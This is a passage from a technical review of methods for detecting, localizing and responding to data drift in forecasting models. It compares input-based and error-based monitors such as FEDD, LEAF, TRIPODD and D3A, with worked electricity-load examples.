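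Groups formed without regard to time may mix affected and unaffected samples, which blurs the difference between the two periods. A decision tree trained to separate earlier samples from later ones finds better boundaries, but it overfits to its training samples, so the engineer can't use them to test the groups. Using more data to form the groups therefore leaves less for testing.

### Conformal localization

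The 2026 paper replaces the separate tests with one procedure that uses all held-out samples together. It builds on conformal prediction, a technique that turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible classes and limits how often the set omits the true one. Here the classes are "before" and "after". If the set for a sample leaves out one of them, the value of the sample reveals its period, so the sample is drifting. The steps are as follows:

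1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking $n$ times at random from the $n$ samples with replacement. This leaves out about 37% of them.
2. Train a classifier on the samples picked, to predict "before" or "after".
3. For each left-out sample $x_i$ and each period $c$, compare the classifier's score $f(c \mid x_i)$ with its scores for the $N_c$ other left-out samples that really came from period $c$. The p-value is
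$$p_c(x_i) = \frac{1 + \#\{k : f(c \mid x_k) \le f(c \mid x_i)\}}{1 + N_c}.$$
4. Keep the smaller of the two p-values.
5. Repeat with new bootstrap samples and take the median for each sample.

Suppose the left-out samples include a clear-noon reading of 620 megawatts and 40 readings from before the panels. The classifier gives the noon reading a low score for "before", and only one of the 40 earlier readings scores as low. The noon reading's p-value for "before" is $2/41$, or 0.049, so the engineer can rule out that period at the 5% level and flag the reading as drifting. The left-out samples only have to calibrate one score, so more of the data can go into training. The classifier doesn't have to form groups either, so it can be a neural network as well as a tree.

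For one trained classifier and independent samples, the p-value for a sample's true period is guaranteed to be at or below $\alpha$ in at most a share $\alpha$ of cases. But the complete procedure can flag a sample through either period, so false flags can reach $2\alpha$ of all samples. Taking the median over bootstraps works as a majority vote, but the median of valid p-values is not always a valid p-value, although twice the median is. Successive hourly loads also violate the independence assumption.

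Small samples also limit the test, because a p-value can't be lower than $1/(1+N_c)$. With 60 samples per window, a bootstrap leaves out about 22 from each, so $N_c$ is about 22 and the lowest possible p-value is around 0.043. A test at the 1% level would never flag anything, however large the change.

Hinder and colleagues tested the conformal method on images and scored it by how well its p-values ranked drifting samples ahead of others. On two easier data sets, in which whole classes of image appeared or vanished, they used 60 images per window, 10 of them drifting in total. The conformal method with a small neural network ranked best. In a subtler test, the only change was whether a fish faced left or right, and no method did better than chance until they used 250 images per window, 98 of them drifting. The conformal method then did best with decision trees, but with a neural network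 it ranked below an older tree-based method, so an operator facing an unknown change can't tell in advance which classifier to use. They leave small samples and changes that affect few samples to future work, and none of their experiments used time series.

### Locating drift takes more data than detecting it

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, measured the gap between detection and localization in a simulation with data in five categories. For a load operator, these could be five types of day. The detection test compares the observed count $O$ of each category in each window with the count $E$ expected if both windows had the same distribution. Category $j$ contributes

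$$g_j = O_j^{\text{ref}} \ln\frac{O_j^{\text{ref}}}{E_j^{\text{ref}}} + O_j^{\text{cur}} \ln\frac{O_j^{\text{cur}}}{E_j^{\text{cur}}},$$

and the alarm depends on the sum over all categories. To locate the drift, Ba computes each category's share of that sum and flags those above $2/r$, where $r$ is the number of categories. With five categories the cutoff is 40%.

Ba changed two of the five categories by a total of 0.05 nats, a unit of distance between distributions. This is roughly the change when one of five equally common categories rises from 20% to 30% and another falls to 10%. With 1,000 samples per window, the test detected the change 99.9% of the time, but the method identified exactly the right two categories only 83% of the time. It did so 61% of the time with 500 samples and 98% with 5,000.

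The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Ba reports that the method flagged an average of 2.4 categories with 500 samples, which is impossible because at most two shares can exceed 40%. The direction makes sense, though, because detection combines evidence from every category, while exact localization requires a correct answer for each one, including those that did not change. Collecting 500 hourly readings takes three weeks, and collecting 5,000 takes seven months. Because neighboring hours resemble each other, these readings also carry less information than the same number of independent samples.

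More data also can't correct a badly chosen cutoff. In the example where one category rises to 30% and another falls to 10%, the rising category's share approaches 37% as the windows grow, and the falling category's approaches 63%. The rising category stays below the 40% cutoff, so the method would miss it even with unlimited data. Ba also proposes reading the direction of a change from the sign of $g_j$, but $g_j$ is never negative when both windows are samples, so the operator has to compare the two frequencies directly.

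### Which feature changed

Sometimes a change affects every sample. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues give the example of a sensor that alters every data point once it starts to degrade. The operator needs to know which feature changed, because a list of drifting samples would do little to explain what happened.

The obvious approach is to compare the distribution of each feature before and after the cut. But this misses changes in the relation between features and target, and it flags changes that do the forecaster no harm. Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, test instead whether a feature has become more or less useful to the model. Their method, TRIPODD, works with the model's risk, meaning its average loss. For a set of features $S$, they compute the risk $R^S$ by setting all other inputs to zero. The gain from adding feature $k$ is $R^S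 - R^{S \cup \{k\}}$. TRIPODD compares this gain in the reference window $p$ and the current window $q$, and takes the largest difference over all sets $S$:

$$d^k = \max_S \left| \left(R_p^S - R_p^{S\cup\{k\}}\right) - \left(R_q^S - R_q^{S\cup\{k\}}\right) \right|.$$

Suppose that adding the temperature forecast lowers a load model's mean squared error from 100 to 60 in the reference window, but only from 100 to 95 in the current window. The gain has fallen from 40 to 5, a difference of 35. To test whether 35 is large, TRIPODD mixes the samples of both windows, splits the mixture at random 100 times and computes the same difference for each split. If a feature's difference exceeds nearly all the random values, the feature counts as a cause of the drift. TRIPODD maximizes the difference over sets of features because some features are useful only in combination.

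In one synthetic test, the target depended on whether exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ was true, or $x_3$ was true. After the change, it depended only on whether $x_1$ or $x_3$ was true. TRIPODD identified exactly the right features, while two methods that compare only feature distributions found none. In another synthetic test, the simpler of those two methods did as well as TRIPODD. Panda and colleagues also replaced the flagged features with their averages and measured how much of the drop in accuracy disappeared. TRIPODD usually had the best score, but on several data sets the effect was about one percentage point or less.

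The evidence for forecasting is thinner, because the tests with known causes all involved classification. On the one synthetic regression task, TRIPODD found every change, but only 40% of its alarms were correct, compared with 80% for ADWIN. TRIPODD would also need changes to work on a load forecaster, whose look-back window alone has 360 hourly inputs. The method divides its 5% error level by the number of features, so with more than five features the level falls below 1%, which 100 random splits can't resolve. An engineer could treat the whole look-back window as one feature and use more splits. The engineer should also center the inputs on their averages, because 0 degrees is a real temperature, not a missing value. TRIPODD also needs true values, so its diagnosis arrives at least one horizon late.

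Knowing which feature has drifted can avoid an unnecessary retraining run. *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports two examples from interviews with practitioners. In one, a model's performance declined because a camera had been moved to a new angle. In the other, a quality check began rejecting good computer motherboards because a new batch had a different height. The camera can be moved back, but the new motherboards are there to stay, so the model has to learn them. When a load forecaster's temperature input drifts, the operator can make the same distinction by comparing the suspect weather station with its neighbors. If they all read two degrees warmer, the weather has changed. If only the suspect station does, the operator should repair it and correct the stored readings.

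### Which values and periods carry the error

*LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) diagnosed drift in a forecasting system for a large US cellular network. The data are 224 measurements per base station per day, starting in January 2018 and extended to March 2022 in later revisions. The models predict quantities such as download volume 180 days ahead, because the operator needs that long to plan new capacity.

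LEAF runs the KSWIN detector on the daily forecast error. When KSWIN detects drift, LEAF ranks the features by how much the error grows when their values are shuffled, groups correlated features and keeps the top feature of each group. For each feature it keeps, it bins the samples by the feature's value and computes the error in each bin. LEAF also charts the signed error by date, so engineers can distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low.

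In early 2022 the detector raised an alarm on download volume, and the top-ranked feature was past download volume. When past volume was between 0.6 and 1.3 million megabytes, the error was more than ten times the training error. The training set had no samples above 1.5 million megabytes. The largest 5% of errors came mostly from suburban base stations, which Liu and colleagues attribute to changes in how people moved after the winter break. The chart by date also showed large overestimates at the busiest stations from March 15 to November 1, 2020, when people in lockdown switched to home broadband.

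These findings show where the model fails, but not why. Shuffling measures how much the model relies on a feature, not how much the feature has changed, and past volume would probably rank first even without drift. Engineers supplied the explanations by matching the dates and places to events they knew about. The forecast horizon also delays the diagnosis, because an error that appears in January 2022 comes from a forecast made in July 2021.

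LEAF uses the diagnosis to choose training data. It discards part of the old training set according to the errors in the bins, then draws new samples most heavily from the bins with the largest errors. Liu and colleagues compared this with retraining on the latest data, either every 30 days or at each alarm. For an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, the average error changed as follows relative to a model that they never retrained:

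| Target | Every 30 days | At each alarm | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download volume | +0.5% | +14.1% | +2.7% |
| Peak active users | +37.1% | +3.8% | −20.5% |
| Download speed | +17.1% | −0.8% | −37.1% |
| Connection success | +6.8% | +5.8% | +4.2% |
| Call drop rate | −33.2% | −21.4% | −71.5% |
| Gaps in voice calls | +0.4% | −8.6% | −16.3% |

LEAF did best on five of the six targets, though on two of the six every form of retraining did worse than not retraining. Its advantage was smaller with CatBoost, a decision-tree model, where it reduced the error on download volume by 32.7%, compared with 31.8% for plain retraining at each alarm. On a version of the data in which the network kept growing, plain retraining at each alarm beat the standard form of LEAF on four of six targets. LEAF did better on five of six only when Liu and colleagues reported the best result over several settings,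 and an operator can't know in advance which setting will do best.

Knowing which periods drifted also helps an operator who would rather exclude data than reweight them. If a program counted one substation twice for three weeks, the signed errors will show a block of underestimates with a clear start and end. The operator can correct those weeks or drop them from future training sets. Deciding whether to exclude the lockdown months is harder, because the readings were accurate and similar conditions could return.

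### Which cluster or series changed

An operator can also detect and locate drift at the same time by running a separate detector on each part of the data, instead of monitoring one average error and diagnosing the drift afterward. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, divide the data into clusters with k-means, run an ADWIN detector on the errors in each, and retrain selectively when one detector raises an alarm.

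Whether a separate detector for each cluster finds a change sooner than one overall detector depends on how local the change is. Suppose there are ten equal clusters and the error rises by 0.2 in one of them. The overall average rises by only 0.02. ADWIN needs about 100 times as many samples to detect a change one-tenth as large, but the cluster receives only a tenth of the samples, so its own detector finds the change about ten times sooner. If the error rises by the same amount in every cluster, the overall detector is about ten times faster than any single cluster's.

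Cabrera Martin and colleagues report up to 75% less retraining effort with competitive accuracy. Frequent retraining on a sliding window of recent data was often more accurate, but needed much more computation and labeling. They simulated drift by perturbing clusters in static tables, which suits a detector organized by cluster, but real drift may not follow cluster boundaries. The tables also had no time order.

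An operator with many series can give each one its own detector, but the false alarms add up. With 412 base stations and a 5% error level, about 21 stations would raise an alarm at each check even if nothing had changed. Ba recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/K$, and flags the series with the $k$ smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, at most a share $\alpha$ of the flagged series will be false alarms on average. But neighboring stations are not independent, and a holiday can push many of them over the threshold together.

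An operator's response to drifting series depends on how the forecaster is built. If each series has its own model, the operator can retrain the models for the flagged series without changing the others. Liu and colleagues train a single model for all base stations, so they can't replace it for the suburbs alone. They instead give the high-error stations more weight in the next training set, which risks changing forecasts for stations where the model was already accurate.

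## The case for watching the inputs

The main advantage of monitoring a forecaster's inputs is speed, because the operator has the inputs before the model makes its forecast. The operator must wait a day for the last true value with the load forecaster, but six months with the cellular network's models. If traffic at some base stations climbs above anything in the training data, an input monitor can warn the operator long before anyone can measure the forecast's error.

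Much of the interest in input-only detection comes from classification, where people often have to label the data by hand. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on fraud screening and similar decisions, links that interest to the frequent lack of labels. At the telecom company Ericsson, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, tested a leading detector designed to need few labels and found that it could require them for up to 100% of the data. The argument from scarce labels is weaker for forecasting, because the true values arrive without anyone having to label them.

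Forecast errors depend on the model as well as the data. Cavalcante (2017), in *An Adaptive Learning System for Time Series Forecasting*, warns that a badly trained model can produce many false alarms or hide real changes. A detector that monitors the series works with any forecaster, so one monitor on a district's load can serve the day-ahead model, the week-ahead model and any models that replace them.

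Some organizations also restrict access to model outputs. The Dutch bank ING forecasts the processor and memory use of its servers two weeks ahead. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) report in *Prepared for the Unknown* that ING's restrictions on extracting outputs ruled out DDM, ADWIN and other detectors that follow a model's performance. The researchers chose FEDD, a detector that uses only the time series.

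### FEDD step by step

FEDD, short for feature extraction drift detection, describes the behavior of a window of the series with eight numbers and monitors those instead of the raw values. Cavalcante argues that well-chosen features can filter out changes in the inputs that don't affect the relation between inputs and targets.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Variance | How widely the values spread |
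| Skewness | How lopsided their distribution is |
| Kurtosis | How prone it is to extreme values |
| Turning-point rate | The share of values that are local peaks or troughs |
| Autocorrelation | How closely values follow those a few steps earlier |
| Partial autocorrelation | The same, without the effect of the steps in between |
| Mutual information | How much one value reveals about a later one, including through nonlinear relations |
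| Bicorrelation | The average product of three values spaced in time |

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Compute the feature vector $a$ of a reference window. ING used eight weeks of data.
2. At each new reading, slide the current window forward by one step and compute its feature vector $b$. ING's current window was two weeks long.
3. Compute the cosine distance between the vectors, which is 0 when they point in the same direction:
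$$d_t = 1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$
4. Update a moving average that gives the newest distance a weight $\lambda$: $Z_t=(1-\lambda)Z_{t-1}+\lambda d_t$.
5. Raise an alarm when $Z_t>\mu_0+C\sigma_Z$, where $\mu_0$ is the usual distance, $\sigma_Z$ is the standard deviation of the moving average and $C$ sets the sensitivity.
6. After an alarm, wait until enough new data have arrived to fill a new reference window, and start again.

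Suppose the distance normally averages 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the operator sets $\lambda=0.2$ and $C=2.5$. For independent distances, $\sigma_Z$ settles at $0.004\sqrt{0.2/1.8}\approx0.0013$, which puts the threshold at 0.0133. A single distance of 0.016 raises the moving average only to 0.0112, but four in a row raise it to 0.0135 and trigger the alarm. Real distances are far from independent, because two-week windows that start an hour apart share 335 of their 336 readings. The formula therefore understates how much the average varies by chance.

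The operator also has to put the features on a common scale. Suppose there are only two features, variance and autocorrelation, and the autocorrelation falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If the variance is 1 in both windows, the cosine distance is about 0.1. If the operator records the same load in megawatts and its variance is 40,000, both vectors point almost entirely along the variance axis and the distance shrinks to about $10^{-10}$. Cavalcante later switched to a distance based on Pearson correlation because he considered it unaffected by the ranges of the features. But one very large feature also pushes that correlation toward 1, so the operator should standardize the series or the features first.

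Combining the features helps because separate alarms on each one fire too often, as Cavalcante found in tests of his later version, which has eleven features. On artificial series, the combined distance also did better than detectors that monitored a model's errors, but on seven real series most of the differences were not statistically significant. He chose each detector's settings to minimize its mistakes against known change points, which an operator doesn't have.

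FEDD needs little memory to monitor many series. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues point out that it stores only the current window, the reference feature vector and the list of distances, not the whole history. ING used FEDD's alarms to decide when to retrain each server's model.

### Testing one feature at a time

Many monitoring tools compare the histogram of each input with its histogram in the reference window. They often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which KSWIN also uses, or the population stability index. For the index, the operator sorts the values into $r$ bins and computes

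$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{r}(p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of bin $j$ in the reference and current windows. Ba works through an example from a banking chatbot, with 5,000 customer requests in each of two weeks:

| Request | Last week | This week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 25% | 33% | 0.0222 |
| Block card | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| Transfer | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
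| Billing | 18% | 15% | 0.0055 |
| Other | 15% | 12% | 0.0067 |
| Total | | | 0.0365 |

By industry convention, an index below 0.10 means little change, one from 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher calls for action. The chatbot's index is well below 0.10, yet chance can't plausibly explain it. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by $nm/(n+m)$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ and $m$ are the sizes of the two samples. Here the product is about 91, far above the 5% limit of 9.5.

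On small samples the convention fails in the opposite direction, by flagging changes that did not happen. Suppose an operator compares one week of hourly temperatures with another, 168 readings each, in ten bins. The multiplier is 84 and the chi-squared distribution averages 9, so the index averages $9/84\approx0.107$ even if nothing has changed. About half of unchanged weeks would count as at least a moderate change, and the dependence between neighboring hours makes this worse. An empty bin also leaves the logarithm undefined. Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that tolerates empty bins.

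Histograms also don't capture the order of the values. If the evening peak moves from 6 pm to 9 pm and keeps its shape, each load value occurs as often as before, so both tests return zero even though the forecasts are wrong every evening. FEDD's features do depend on order, and would change if a smooth load curve became jagged. But they average over the whole window and don't account for the time of day, so they don't detect the shift either. An operator has to compare 6 pm loads with earlier 6 pm loads to detect it.

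### Monitoring a learned representation

An operator can also monitor the representation a neural network computes from the inputs. A network trained on the task should keep the information that matters for it and drop some of the noise. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called ALERT. It trains a small network on the original labeled data and uses the outputs of the upper layers as the representation. It then runs the original and new data through the network with its weights fixed.

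ALERT applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the stability index twice, once to the data and once to the representations. It averages the two p-values into $\bar p$ and the two indices into $\overline{\mathrm{PSI}}$, and computes a score for retraining:

$$U=\frac12\left[(1-\bar p)+\frac{1}{1+e^{-\overline{\mathrm{PSI}}}}\right].$$

A high score favors retraining, but a low one is harder to interpret. The index is never negative, so the second term is always at least 0.5, and p-values average 0.5 on unchanged data. Unchanged data therefore scores around 0.5 rather than near 0. With large samples, even trivial differences can also produce small p-values. Each data set in the main experiment had 16,290 samples, enough to make a gap of 1.5 percentage points between two distribution functions statistically significant.

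That experiment used Bluetooth signal strengths to estimate a transmitter's position. The signals are weaker in spring than in winter because leaves weaken them. Of 30 test sets, ten contained drift. ALERT flagged nine of those ten and wrongly flagged one of the 20 unchanged sets. The best of ten standard tests flagged eight drifted sets and wrongly flagged ten unchanged ones. ALERT took 17 seconds per check, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the others, but the difference would hardly matter to an operator who checks once a day.

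The size of ALERT's lead is hard to trust. The stability index on its own flagged 18 of the 20 unchanged sets and only two of the ten drifted ones. That is worse than guessing and suggests that the index's settings didn't suit the data. Tziouvaras and colleagues also tested only classifiers.

A neural forecaster's hidden layers already provide a representation to monitor, but each model then needs its own detector, whereas one detector on the inputs can serve many models. The representation may also omit an input that becomes important later. If cloud cover had little effect on load during training, the hidden layers contain little information about it. Once a district has rooftop solar panels, an unusually cloudy month will make the forecasts less accurate but barely change the representation.

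### When a change in the inputs does no harm

An alarm on the inputs doesn't mean that the forecasts have become worse. *What Changed?* (2026) warns that retraining when only the inputs have shifted is wasteful and sometimes harmful, and recommends milder responses, such as giving some training samples more weight. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) count a change as drift only if it raises the model's error. Their models estimate the state of a radio channel from known signals, and the researchers hide some of those signals and measure how well the model reconstructs them. The equivalent for load would be to hide the last 24 hours and forecast them from the hours before, which amounts to checking yesterday's forecast.

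Many neural forecasters already cancel the most common harmless change, a shift in level. They use reversible instance normalization, or RevIN, which rescales each look-back window by its own mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ and reverses the step on the output:

$$\tilde x=\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x},\qquad \hat y=\sigma_x f(\tilde x)+\mu_x.$$

A window of three loads, 400, 500 and 600 megawatts, has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so the network $f$ receives −1, 0 and 1. If the output is 0.5, the forecast is 550. When the aluminum smelter adds 200 megawatts to every reading, the network still receives the same inputs, and the forecast rises to 750 as it should. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the raw loads would raise an alarm even though the change no longer harms the forecasts.

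This takes time, however. Thirty-six hours after the smelter connects, only a tenth of a 360-hour window includes its load, so the window's mean has risen by just 20 megawatts. The network has to infer the other 180 megawatts from the step in the latest readings, which it may never have learned to do. The change is fully harmless only after 15 days, when the whole window includes the smelter's load.

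Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, tested RevIN with one forecasting architecture. When the model predicted a day of electricity use from the week before, the mean squared error was 23.55 with a single normalization for all the data and 0.59 with a simplified RevIN. The test customers were not in the training set, so much of the gain may come from differences in size between customers rather than drift over time. On road traffic data, using the simplified RevIN raised the error from 6.51 to 7.27.

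The method also discards information. A cold week that averages 900 megawatts and a mild one that averages 500 can look the same after rescaling, even if different evening loads follow. Berthelier and colleagues found that the method doesn't correct for changes in the relation between the look-back window and the horizon. According to *NoRIN* (2026), RevIN and several of its successors only shift and rescale a window, so they can't correct a change in the shape of its distribution, such as the load becoming more lopsided.

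When a forecaster normalizes its input windows, an operator can reduce the number of harmless alarms by normalizing each window the same way before running the detector. The detector then no longer flags shifts in level and scale that don't reach the network. Some of the remaining alarms will still be harmless.

Gaps in the data can also look like drift. FEDD needs a continuous series, so Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues dropped missing readings and joined the rest together. If the load follows a daily sine wave and a faulty logger loses the six lowest hours every night, the variance of the joined series falls by about 40%, although demand is the same. The researchers saw no false alarm of this kind at ING, but they recommend monitoring missing values separately so that an engineer can check whether gaps caused an alarm.

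### When the relation changes first

Pham and colleagues raise the more serious objection that detectors without labels can't reliably find concept drift when the inputs look the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes criminals who change how they commit fraud while their transactions keep the same distribution.

Experiments confirm that detectors that monitor only the inputs can miss changes in how the labels depend on them. In *What Changed?*, a detector that learns to tell recent inputs from older ones found a shift in the inputs within 1,000 samples. But it missed every change in the rule that assigns the labels in SEA and STAGGER, two standard artificial streams. The simulations in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) changed one mechanism in the data but not the input distribution. A classifier's precision fell substantially, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov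 test on the affected mechanism did not detect the change. Both failures were inevitable because the simulated changes did not alter the inputs.

Cavalcante replies that in a time series, a change in the target's distribution always reaches the inputs "with some delay", because targets later become inputs. That delay can be long, as the load example shows.

Suppose the district's rooftop panels all start working on the same Monday and the following weeks are clear. The panels reduce each of the five hourly load readings from 11 am to 3 pm by 60 megawatts. Load at those hours normally has a day-to-day standard deviation of about 80 megawatts, and the forecaster's error is about 20 megawatts. The forecasts for Monday midday, made on Sunday, are wrong, and the operator could not have detected the change from their inputs because the past load, the weather forecast and the calendar were all normal.

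The first evidence is the 11 am reading on Monday, which is both a new input and the true value for the earlier forecast. The forecast error is already three times its usual size, but the reading is only one slightly low value among 360 inputs. Even after 15 days, only 75 of the 360 loads in the look-back window have changed. If the midday loads are roughly normally distributed, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between this window and an old one is about 0.06. That is below the 5% threshold of 0.10, so the test will probably miss the panels altogether.

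A monitor that compares midday loads only with earlier midday loads does better. The distance is then about 0.29, which exceeds the threshold after about 45 readings, or nine days. Detection would take longer in practice, because the five readings from one day resemble each other. The forecaster also receives the lower loads as input during this time and may partly adjust to them, so an alarm can arrive after the worst errors have passed.

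Cavalcante's reply therefore holds for this example, but the inputs give a later and weaker signal than the errors do. The reply fails completely for forecasters that don't use past load as an input, such as the French models that missed the 2020 lockdown.

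## The case for watching the forecast errors

The French models that missed the 2020 lockdown received ordinary weather and calendar data, so a monitor on their inputs would have raised no alarm. Comparing their forecasts with the measured load was enough to reveal the failure. In *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms*, Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2025) argue that companies that forecast demand should monitor whether the forecasts stay accurate, and they regard instability in the data as a second-order problem. Monitoring accuracy is also simpler, because a model may have hundreds of input streams but needs only one stream of errors. Managers can also understand worsening forecasts more easily than a statistic such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

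### What an error contains

Let $m_t(X)=\mathbb{E}_t[Y\mid X]$ be the best possible forecast of the target $Y$ from the inputs $X$ at time $t$. The expected squared error of a forecaster $f$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_t[(Y-f(X))^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[\mathrm{Var}_t(Y\mid X)]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[(m_t(X)-f(X))^2]}_{\text{gap}}.$$

The noise is variation that no model with these inputs could predict. The gap measures how far the model is from the best possible forecast, and retraining can reduce it.

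Rooftop solar widens the gap because $m_t$ falls at midday while $f$ stays the same. A record heat wave doesn't change $m_t$, but it also widens the gap because it moves the inputs to temperatures where $f$ fits badly. An ordinary hot July changes the inputs without widening the gap, so it raises no alarm. An operator who monitors errors therefore doesn't have to decide whether a heat wave counts as drift.

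A weakness of watching the errors is that they can also grow when the noise does, for example in a stormy month. Comparing the model with a naive forecast, as the MASE does, partly solves this problem. Suppose the model's mean absolute error is usually 20 megawatts and that of a naive forecast, which repeats the load from 48 hours earlier, is 50. In a stormy month the errors might rise to 30 and 75, which leaves their ratio at 0.4. If rooftop panels raise the model's error to 30 while the naive forecast's error stays near 50, the ratio climbs to 0.6. The comparison is rough because a storm may not raise both errors in proportion.

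### Error monitors for any model

Business planning software has a simple version of this idea. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* describes a tracking signal, which is the sum of the signed errors divided by their mean absolute deviation. When the signal exceeds a limit, the software sends the planner a message to check the forecast model. In the smelter example, if the mean absolute deviation is a plain average of the error sizes and the limit is 4, the signal reaches 4.05 on day 10, two days before the CUSUM alarm.

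The tracking signal is faster there because it subtracts no allowance, but this also makes it prone to false alarms on a long record. The sum of independent errors tends to move further from zero as the days pass. After 100 unchanged days its standard deviation is ten times that of a single error, and without a reset the signal would be above 4 or below −4 about 75% of the time.

Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy*, a Bank of England paper, point out that the usual statistical tests put so much weight on avoiding false alarms that they often miss a breakdown in a small sample. Their proposed procedure takes account of the consequences for policymakers of missing a breakdown. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, apply sequential changepoint tests to the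 errors, an approach that works with any forecasting model.

Hu and colleagues designed their monitor for a delivery company that forecasts demand in 32 areas of London. Every evening a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts the 60 quarter-hours of the next business day for each area. A day later the program computes the 60 errors and tests whether their average differs from that of a reference batch. If it does, the program alerts an engineer, who decides whether to retrain, and the new errors become the reference. Otherwise, the new errors join the reference and the model stays in service. Hu and colleagues report more accurate forecasts than with any alternative they tried except daily retraining, which they consider too expensive.

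If nothing had changed, testing 32 areas at the 5% level would still give the engineer an average of 1.6 false alerts a day. The test is also two-sided, so some alerts will mean that the forecasts have improved.

### D3A

For neural forecasters, the method that set the pattern is D3A, short for "concept drift detection and adaptation", which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*, introduced. They start from a dilemma in online updating. A large learning rate adapts the model quickly but makes it sensitive to noise, while a small one keeps it stable but leaves it behind after a sudden change. D3A takes small steps most of the time and makes a large update when the errors jump. For each new forecast, the program does the following:

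1. It compares the forecast with the true values, computes the loss and takes one small training step.
2. It appends the loss to a list and stores the input and target in a memory that holds only the newest $w$ pairs. The default for $w$ is 16.
3. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all $n$ losses in the list, and the mean $\tilde\mu$ of the latest $w$.
4. It computes the score
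$$z=\frac{\tilde\mu-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt n}.$$
5. If the list holds more than $w$ losses and $z$ exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm, tunes the whole network on the stored pairs and empties the list. Only a rise in the loss can trigger this, because a fall means that the model is doing well.
6. After every $m_t$ steps, where the user chooses $m_t$, it tunes the network and empties the list even if there was no alarm.

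Zhang and colleagues force the reset because a few very large losses would otherwise keep $\mu$ too high and hide later increases in loss, and because users can time the reset for when the model is idle. But the published algorithm also tunes the network at each reset, so D3A retrains both on an alarm and on a schedule.

Tuning a whole network takes time, so a faster variant tunes only the final linear layer. It starts with a large learning rate and cuts it to a third whenever the training loss stops falling. On two data sets, this variant ran about as fast as the models without D3A and lost little accuracy.

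### Adding noise to older data

Sixteen examples are too few to train a network, and tuning on them alone can erase what it learned earlier. D3A therefore keeps a second, much larger memory of examples from before the alarm. It adds noise to each input, with the same variance as that input, and leaves the targets unchanged. D3A then trains the network to minimize the loss on the new examples plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the noisy older ones. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 for data sets with many variables and to 0.1 for the others.

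They justify the noise with a linear model. A linear forecaster predicts $\langle x,w\rangle$, and the weights with the lowest squared error are $w=\Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}[yx]$, where $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ describes how the inputs vary together. Let $\Sigma$ refer to all the data and $\Sigma_A$ to the older data alone. Zhang and colleagues assume that the older data dominate $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, which they then replace by its value on those data, $z_A$. This gives

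$$w_*=\Sigma^{-1}z_A,\qquad w_A=\Sigma_A^{-1}z_A,$$

where $w_*$ is the ideal solution and $w_A$ is the result of training on older data only. The two differ only because $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_A$ do.

Next they suppose that the older inputs contain groups of strongly correlated features, while the features of the new inputs are uncorrelated, so that $\Sigma_B=\alpha I$. Adding independent noise $u$ with variance $\tau$ to each older input changes the matrix to

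$$\mathbb{E}[(x+u)(x+u)^\top]=\Sigma_A+\tau I,$$

but leaves $z_A$ the same, because the noise averages zero and is unrelated to $y$. The larger diagonal makes the older data look more like the mixture of old and new. Zhang and colleagues bound the extra prediction error by the square of the distance between the two matrices, and prove that the noise does not increase this distance if the correlations are within a certain range.

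The argument is narrower than the name D3A suggests, because it uses one output function $y(x)$ for both periods and so covers data drift but not concept drift. It also assumes uncorrelated inputs, which describes load poorly because neighboring hours resemble each other before and after a change.

The approximation of $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ can also lead to the wrong slope. Suppose load rises by 2 megawatts per degree in both periods, and temperature, measured from its average, has a variance of 1. Then $z_A=2$ and $\Sigma_A=1$, so the older data give the correct slope of 2. Adding noise of variance 1 reduces the slope to $2/(1+1)=1$. The argument does not cover this case because it treats the outputs in the new data as negligible. In practice the noise may help simply because it shrinks the weights, which is a common way to keep a model from overfitting a small sample.

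### Results on six data sets

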